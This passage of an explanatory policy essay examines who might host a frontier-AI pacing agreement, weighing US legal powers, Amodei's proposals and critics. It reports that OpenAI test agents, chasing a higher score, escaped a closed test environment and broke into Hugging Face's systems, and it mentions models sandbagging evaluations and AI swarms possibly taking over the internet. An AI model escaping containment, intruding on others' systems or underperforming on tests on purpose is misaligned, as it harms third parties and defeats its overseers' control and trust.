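# Who should host an agreement to pace frontier AI, and how fast governments can act

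## What a pacing agreement is and who has asked for one

A pacing agreement is a deal to limit how fast the most capable AI systems improve. It would be made between the companies that build those systems or between the governments with authority over them. Development would continue, but more slowly than competition would otherwise drive it. The idea became central to AI policy in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a public letter to the US government. Several of those companies' chief executives endorsed pacing in September, but they have not settled who should host an agreement. The host would convene the parties and set, check, enforce and revise the limits. The candidates are the US government, the companies, a bargain between the United States and China, an international body, and the US states or the European Union.

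### Frontier AI and the feedback loop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta. Their main physical input is compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which an inspector can count in operations or chips. Each company splits its compute between developing new models and inference, which means running finished models, much of it for paying customers. Several pacing proposals work by changing that split.

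The worry about speed comes from automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test new ones. If each new system is also better at this work, the result is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which each generation of AI speeds up the building of the next. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Code is only part of research, so that figure does not show that the feedback loop is complete. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI systems to be doing perhaps "a significant fraction" of the company's research by March 2028 (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*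 (2026) that AI had already been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors.

### Pacing and pausing

A pause is a temporary halt to some or all frontier AI development. Campaigners asked for a six-month pause in a 2023 open letter. In October 2025, more than 800 signatories called for a halt to the development of AI that surpasses human intelligence (The Nation Thailand, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, 2025). *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a more conditional scheme in which developers would stop when tests found dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought companies should pause in that situation.

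Pacing is a matter of degree. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating the time at which AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. They lay out four ways to do it, starting with the crudest:

1. Companies must spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Frontier training stops, so this amounts to a pause, which the group treats as a stopgap.
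2. Companies must spend at least, say, 70% of compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. Companies may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
4. Companies must keep their estimated risk of causing a catastrophe below a ceiling, with outside assessors making the estimate.

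The group would choose either the second or the third, then move to the fourth if institutions could handle it. Models would keep improving under any of the last three. Amodei describes pacing as giving companies enough time to make models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, and he too says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

### The letter of 28 July 2026

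The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to back international work on the tools, both technical and institutional, that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argue that society may therefore need the option to buy time, but that no company or country wants to slow down on its own and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist.

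The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. Much of the early reaction missed this, though the wording is clear. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed without knowing "whether or when" a slowdown might be necessary, because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

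The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. A copy of the list saved on the first day had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub, 2026). The count was 1,273 on 30 July (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, 2026) and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

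Andrew Trask set the first evening's signatures against headcounts from LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the result in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
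| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The Google row is rough and probably too high, because Mowshowitz reads the headcount as DeepMind's alone, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. About half of all signatories were from Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that senior people signed at a much higher rate than 4%. The company formerly called xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

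Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic linked it to its own research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI was more conditional, saying that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government" on the tools. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language.

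The count is good evidence that people close to the work think the option is worth having. We can infer little from it about which policies they support, because the drafters chose words that people with quite different views could sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban in the near future, a position far from Ball's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter was vague. He wanted it to mention an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with Soares on the merits but thought, probably correctly, that the word "stop" would have put off many signatories.

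### The incident behind the change of mood

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, mainly Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on the test. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had detected and contained it.

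The letter appeared a week later. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had made OpenAI pause its own model training. In September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws described the summer's reports of misbehaving agents as a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The movement began before the incident was disclosed, as Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, nearly seven weeks earlier.

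### Why nobody wants to slow alone

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Anthropic had already said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else, according to an earlier news report quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026).

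Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In this example, two developers, A and B, can each slow down or keep racing. Each cell shows A's payoff first and B's second, on an illustrative scale from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

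If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. A therefore races either way. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3. The table applies equally well to the United States and China, and the economist Christian Catalini made the point by asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

An agreement helps only if it changes these payoffs. In this table, a party scores 1 point more by racing than by slowing, whatever the other does. Suppose a host detects a breach with probability *q* and then imposes a penalty *P*. Slowing becomes the better choice when *q* × *P* is greater than 1. If the host catches half of all breaches, for example, the penalty has to exceed 2. If either *q* or *P* is zero, racing remains the better choice, however large the other is.

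The table is a simplification, because companies sometimes slow down alone for a while. OpenAI did so after the incident and again in September, when it delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Those were short delays to the company's own models, whereas the dilemma applies to long delays.

The ranking is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks an uncontrollable AI would harm its builder along with everyone else may prefer a joint slowdown (the 3) to winning the race (the 4). If both parties rank them this way, each will slow as long as it trusts the other to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it depends less on penalties and more on reliable information about the other side. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have had something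 like this in mind when he signed the letter to help "establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

### Amodei's three steps

The letter did not specify the tools. Amodei offered a plan in his essay of 12 September 2026. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that researchers can learn a lot about this from current models, and that even an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk.

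The plan's first step is embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei named METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, as an example. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. According to Parekh's summary of the terms in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), the evaluators can publish without Anthropic's editorial control, apart from redactions on limited grounds such as security and commercial confidentiality.

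In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Parekh reports that Amodei prefers limits in the form of capability checkpoints. For example, a model able to break out of common test environments could be released only with certified evidence that it behaves as intended.

The last step is global coordination. Amodei thought a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible, but that testing before release through a global standards body would be hard to enforce. He considered a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the US-Soviet SALT agreements on nuclear arms, barely possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon. He also argued that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian states allows, so he paired pacing with tighter controls on chips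 for China.

Altman agreed the same day in a post that Reece (2026) reproduced in *Pacing the frontier*, and said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. Amodei followed the essay in November with an outline for US legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

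### The five jobs of a host

Any plan needs someone to convene the parties. Convening companies is partly a legal problem, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support" for this reason. For an agreement among countries, the host needs enough standing with both sides that they will come.

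The host then has to set limits, and the advocates of pacing disagree about what to limit. Amodei considers caps on inputs such as training compute easier to game than checkpoints. The AI Futures Project likes compute shares because auditors can count them, but admits that a fixed share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when extra time is least useful. A ceiling on risk fits the purpose better but depends far more on the assessors' judgement.

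To verify the limits, inspectors must confirm that the compute a company reports as serving customers is actually used for that. They must also test unreleased models and watch for developers who train a model to underperform on the tests.

The host must also enforce the agreement, because inspectors who find a breach may not be able to do anything about it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators who work in a company's offices at its invitation, for a fraction of its engineers' pay, will end up either applying for jobs there or hopelessly outmatched. This is a reason not to rely on evaluators to hold a company to a limit that has become expensive,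 though it doesn't reduce the value of what they might publish.

Finally, the host must revise the limits as the technology changes. The AI Futures Project would first require about 5% of compute to go to published safety research, and raise that towards 25% once the rule was working. It would also adjust the shares as measured capabilities rose, and tighten or relax the ceiling on risk depending on what China did. Carroll, who was working at OpenAI, expected significantly riskier models "every couple of weeks". At that rate, a host that needed a new statute or treaty for each adjustment would be regulating models that the companies had already replaced.

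## The case for starting with Washington

Nearly all frontier AI companies are American, so one government already has authority over them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues name seven leading US developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, SSI and Thinking Machines. DeepMind is headquartered in London, but US law reaches it through its US parent company, Alphabet.

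Counts of models and compute also show the US ahead, though the figures are getting old. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* credited US institutions with 40 of the notable models of 2024, Chinese ones with 15 and European ones with 3. The research group Epoch AI put the US share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 75% in March 2025 and China's at 15%, using a dataset that covered only 10–20% of the total. For pacing, the lead in time matters more than either share. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei thinks US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

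Washington's reach abroad comes mainly from chips. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the advanced ones. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but US export rules cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American tools or software. Amodei wants Congress to tighten these controls and backs three bills that would do so. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

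The case for starting with Washington depends largely on whether the companies can bind themselves. Amodei thinks they can't. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told the same outlet that "there is no path forward without regulation". Fist and colleagues go further and argue that "only democratically accountable leaders possess the legitimacy and power" to move talent and compute on the scale that pacing may need. The US government can also offer Beijing limits on all US companies and changes to its chip controls, while Anthropic can't promise China anything about what OpenAI will do.

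Even some people who consider an international deal essential would start with the United States. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead allows. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland nevertheless recommends that the United States first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate.

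Another argument for starting with Washington is defensive. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects Congress or the White House to intervene soon, whatever the companies want, because the speed of progress will start to frighten politicians. If nobody has prepared a good method by then, they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab or two. This forecast is fairly plausible after the summer of 2026, and it makes preparation in Washington worthwhile even for people who would prefer another host.

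### What the law already allows

Congress has not passed a law designed to slow domestic AI research, so a president who wanted to act at once would have to adapt powers meant for other purposes.

Export control is the quickest of Washington's tools. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. The department can cut off a foreign developer's chips or attach conditions to their sale. It can also control the export of models. A January 2025 rule required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most capable closed models, though the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. The act exempts such rules from the usual public consultation, and the department can impose a requirement on a single company by letter.

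But this power covers exports. A company that trains a model in Texas on chips it bought in the United States exports nothing. The closest the act comes to domestic research is the "deemed export" rule, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Commerce could use this rule to obstruct companies with many foreign scientists, but it would obstruct their safety researchers just as much, and a team made up entirely of Americans could continue working.

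The Defense Production Act of 1950 does apply inside the country. It lets the president prioritise defence contracts over a company's other orders, allocate materials and facilities, and demand information from industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the last of these powers to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act also gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. A future president could therefore use the act to find out who is training what, to claim compute for defensive work, and perhaps to protect a voluntary pacing deal from antitrust law.

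To cap training under the Defense Production Act, the government would have to argue that compute is a scarce material and that allocating it away from AI research promotes national defence. The act's wording is broad enough to allow the attempt, but governments have mostly used it to get more of something produced. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for regulatory decisions of vast economic importance, and a cap on the country's most valuable industry would very likely face that test. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

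Procurement needs no new law. Agencies could refuse to buy models from any company that lacks embedded evaluators or ignores a waiting period. But these terms bind only companies that want the contract, and a company that expects to win the race may decide to forgo it. The terms must also relate to purchasing. Several federal appeals courts blocked Biden's 2021 vaccine mandate for contractors because they thought the procurement statute did not authorise it. Contracts seem more useful for paying companies to do things. Fist and colleagues suggest that the government subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams, which work on making models behave as intended, and pay for better monitoring of models.

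That leaves a new statute, the only one of the four that could openly limit the pace of training. Congress could require a licence for frontier training, set a waiting period, pay for inspectors and impose fines, and it could let an agency adjust the limits without another vote. The statute could not bind a developer in China. A bill also needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

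Bills before Congress would supply some of the information such a law needs. The transparency provisions of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that had shown, unprompted, that they could materially accelerate AI research. These reports would help officials see how fast a company was moving, but someone would still need the authority to slow it down.

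### Amodei's outline for a statute

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 proposes to supply that authority. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and offers five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they begin to train it or to use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, examine frontier models. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that presents an unacceptable risk.
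3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. A qualified agency blocks models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a "license to train". That description is fair, and the two principles go well beyond the disclosure bills. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process so that officials do not make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still give the government the power because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the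 public's risks against their own profits.

The speed limit is the most precise of the five. A company that finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities than before would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which the agency could lengthen substantially. Research could continue with the previous model in the meantime, but each new model would start contributing to its successors later than it otherwise would.

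Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is two to three times as long as the wait because the lag builds up over several generations. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland estimates a median delay of about two months to the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The two results agree partly because they come from the same family of forecasting models, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

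In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait yields about a third of a year, so the agency's discretion to extend the wait matters more than its initial length. A longer wait would also reduce the US lead further. If China neither slowed down nor followed the rule, a four-month delay would use up a third to two-thirds of a lead of six to twelve months.

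### What Anthropic does without a law

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. The company has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next generation from November until at least January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and it is moving more than 100 additional technical staff into safety and security work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

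Amodei described the six-week delay as "very substantial" in such a close race. It may cost Anthropic a good deal commercially, but Lifland estimates that it sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

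The best evidence for starting with Washington is probably Anthropic's own waiting period. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued hardest for such a wait and recommends at least 60 days for every company, but he has set only 14 for Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors, who had bought into the company's flotation earlier that month. A US law would impose the same wait on Anthropic's American competitors and so remove much of the disadvantage of being the first to adopt it.

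### Preparing before deciding

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the government prepare to pace AI before deciding whether to do so. In its report on the July letter, the institute accepts that companies are automating more of their research, but notes that independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in capabilities as of August 2026. It therefore proposes "if-then" pacing. Officials would set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research are too risky. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute into serving customers or into safety work.

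The report makes 23 recommendations, chosen to be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless. Fist and colleagues say the US government currently lacks the institutions to keep up with automated research, let alone coordinate a pacing strategy. To add state capacity, they would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI. The institute has previously recommended a staff of 184 for CAISI. Fist and colleagues would give it at least $84 million a year, and they expect that managing a real response would take substantially more.

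The proposal focuses more on CAISI's position than on its size. CAISI would have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, place its own staff inside frontier companies and advise on export controls. The White House would confirm Commerce as the lead department for frontier AI, and the National Security Agency would help companies protect their models from theft. Intelligence agencies would watch Chinese developers closely enough to warn of dangerous progress or broken commitments. For a host, this monitoring is as important as anything CAISI does, because a government that can't see what its rival is doing will be reluctant to hold its own companies back.

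The institute wants Washington to use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures, so that an international agreement remains possible. Countries with national AI institutes would do similar work together. Most of the practical effort would go into verification technology, which might let each side check how the other uses its chips without seeing its secrets. Fist and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on this. They propose a consortium of government and industry to fund them, set up hardware for testing and build one data centre whose workloads outsiders can fully verify.

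None of the 23 recommendations would give an agency power to block a training run. One of the institute's criteria is to avoid a new regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. So two of the main proposals for federal action differ on whether Washington should have the power that would make it most effective. The institute's position is easier to defend if there are years to prepare. If the feedback loop is as close as Amodei believes, a government with good information but no authority would be badly placed to respond.

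### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March 2026, thinks companies are already misusing the idea. When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September, Sacks told them to go ahead, since companies that did not want superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. But he objected to what they wanted from government, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks argued that an antitrust waiver would let them "form a cartel" and that an approval process would replace product liability, which he thinks already disciplines them.

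Sacks called the November outline "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He argued that audits, evaluators and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies making small custom models cannot. He is right that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller budget. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with an annual budget of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, and one with a budget of $100 million would spend 20%.

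The outline addresses the concern about small models well, since its rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The $100 million developer would pay nothing unless its models became nearly as capable as the leaders'. Amodei also rejects the trade that Sacks suspects. Complying with the law would not shield a company from liability, and states could set stricter rules than the federal ones in most areas. A company seeking protection would normally ask for a liability shield and limits on stricter state rules.

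Sacks's objection is still partly right. Somebody has to define "near the frontier", and the companies already there have the most expertise to offer and the most to gain from the definition. The exemption may also be hard to keep. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. If Congress extended the rules to cover those, Sacks's objection would apply in full. A start-up that reached the frontier would also face the full cost of the rules just as it began to compete. These problems are reasons to keep the rules narrow and to have the government, not the companies, choose and pay the evaluators. They don't show that a voluntary slowdown would work. Sacks advises the companies to agree among themselves but doesn't explain how any of them would know that the others had complied.

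### Washington as a host

The table rates the US government on the five jobs of a host, first with its current powers and then with those it would have under a statute like the one Amodei proposes.

| Job | With existing powers | With a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| Convene the parties | Strong with US companies, partial with China | The same, with more to offer China |
| Set limits | Weak: no clear power over domestic training | Strong in law, if the agency has enough experts |
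| Verify | Weak: CAISI is small and company access is voluntary | Partial: good access at home, immature technology abroad |
| Enforce | Partial: chips and contracts | Strong at home, unchanged abroad |
| Revise the limits | Partial: fast for exports only | Partial to strong, depending on the agency's discretion |

The rating for convening is based partly on what the White House has already done. It brought the leading companies together to sign a voluntary accord on superintelligence on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, and it has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the accord left the companies to police themselves, so it isn't evidence of how well Washington would do the other four jobs.

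Most of the improvement in the right-hand column depends on a law that Congress has not passed. The rating for revision is the hardest to settle because an agency that could lengthen a waiting period by its own order might keep up with new models, but Congress would first have to create that agency. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

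## The case against Washington as host

The US government has authority over the leading AI companies, but in the autumn of 2026 it mostly said it didn't want to use it, which makes that authority of little use. Critics also doubt that Washington would keep a promise for long, that other countries would follow it, and that it could be fair in a race it is trying to win. Others think no government should have the power to pace AI.

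### A government that does not want the job

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day, Trump phoned in to a conference where Jensen Huang was speaking and called the warnings a hoax. He also wrote online that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

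Trump also rejected international control of AI, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for it. Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026) reports that he compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming. Trump said the Justice Department would monitor the technology, but "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

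Vice President JD Vance was more ambivalent. He told reporters that the companies' appeals for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", but also that the government wanted to "regulate smartly", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). On the *All-In* podcast he accepted that Amodei was sincere and not seeking regulatory capture, the motive David Sacks alleges. But his advice was much the same as Sacks's. Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", and dismissing the idea of "a one-world governance structure". Sacks had told the companies more bluntly to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

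Congress is unlikely to force the president to act. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) judged agreement on federal AI rules "almost unimaginable" in 2026 and probably until early 2029, whoever won the midterm elections. *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay* (Parks, 2026) reported that the decisive debate over legislation may now take place in the next Congress, which Democrats will lead. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) points out that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. An override would need many Republican votes.

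The best reply is that the administration's position is less fixed than its slogans suggest. Trump conceded in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" on AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium but said he would call a vote "if we had the solution". Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a narrower plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

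The administration has also shown that it will stop a model when it sees a threat. In June 2026 it used export controls to ban two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. So its objection is to standing limits, especially those set by others, rather than to intervention itself.

This makes a reporting law conceivable before 2029, but a law limiting the pace of frontier AI much less so. The accord the White House hosted on 29 September is representative of what this administration will sponsor. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes it as a "morally binding" document that leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

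Waiting for a more willing president may take too long. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. That period ends in September 2027 at the latest, sixteen months before the next president takes office.

### Promises that a successor can drop

A president can commit the United States to an international agreement in several ways. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. Some agreements, including most trade deals, instead need a simple majority in both houses of Congress. A president can also make an executive agreement alone, within existing presidential powers, or give a political commitment that has no legal force.

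The quicker routes are easier to reverse. In March 2015, while President Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republicans warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew from the deal three years later. The table compares that exit with three others.

| Agreement | How the US joined | How it left | Time as a party |
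|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement on climate | Obama accepted it in 2016 without a Senate vote | Trump left in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, Trump left again in January 2026 | 4 years, then nearly 5 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment, 2015 | Trump left in May 2018 | Nearly 3 years |
| INF Treaty, banning ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Senate vote of 93 to 5, 1988 | Trump left in August 2019 | 31 years |
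| Open Skies Treaty, allowing observation flights | Senate consent, 1993; in force from 2002 | Trump left in November 2020 | Nearly 19 years |

The two agreements with Senate consent lasted far longer. Four cases are too few to show that Senate consent was the reason, and a list of exits leaves out the agreements the United States has kept. The circumstances also differed. Washington left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The Obama administration had first made that accusation in 2014, and NATO allies supported it. By contrast, international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran to be within the nuclear deal's limits when Trump abandoned the agreement. Iran is the more worrying precedent for a government thinking of slowing its own AI companies in return for an American promise, because the United States left despite Iran's compliance.

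Senate consent doesn't stop a president from withdrawing either. The Constitution doesn't specify who may end a treaty. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court declined to decide the question. Presidents have since withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. The Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that Congress had required by law.

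Even if Congress wrote a pacing agreement's limits into domestic law, a president might not enforce them. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's US business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it for about a year while he arranged a sale. Legislation would still make the agreement harder to leave, since a later president would need a new act to repeal the limits. Congress could also restrict withdrawal directly, as it did in December 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested that law.

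Another answer is to make the agreement flexible enough that no party needs to abandon it. *Don't Let International Law Get In the Way of Peace and Prosperity* (2026), a speech from the US Trade Representative's office, argues that release clauses make a long-term contract more durable because the parties can renegotiate when conditions change. That suits pacing, where the limits would need frequent revision anyway. But an easy exit also makes it easier for a party to move suddenly past the agreed limit, which is known as breakout.

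How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown has to last. If Amodei's extra year or two is enough, an agreement signed early in a presidential term could serve its purpose before the next president took office. Even the Iran deal lasted longer than that. If Lifland is right that the slowdown would take many years, the agreement would have to survive at least one change of president and probably more, and a promise from the White House alone would be almost useless as the basis for a deal.

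### Why other governments might not follow

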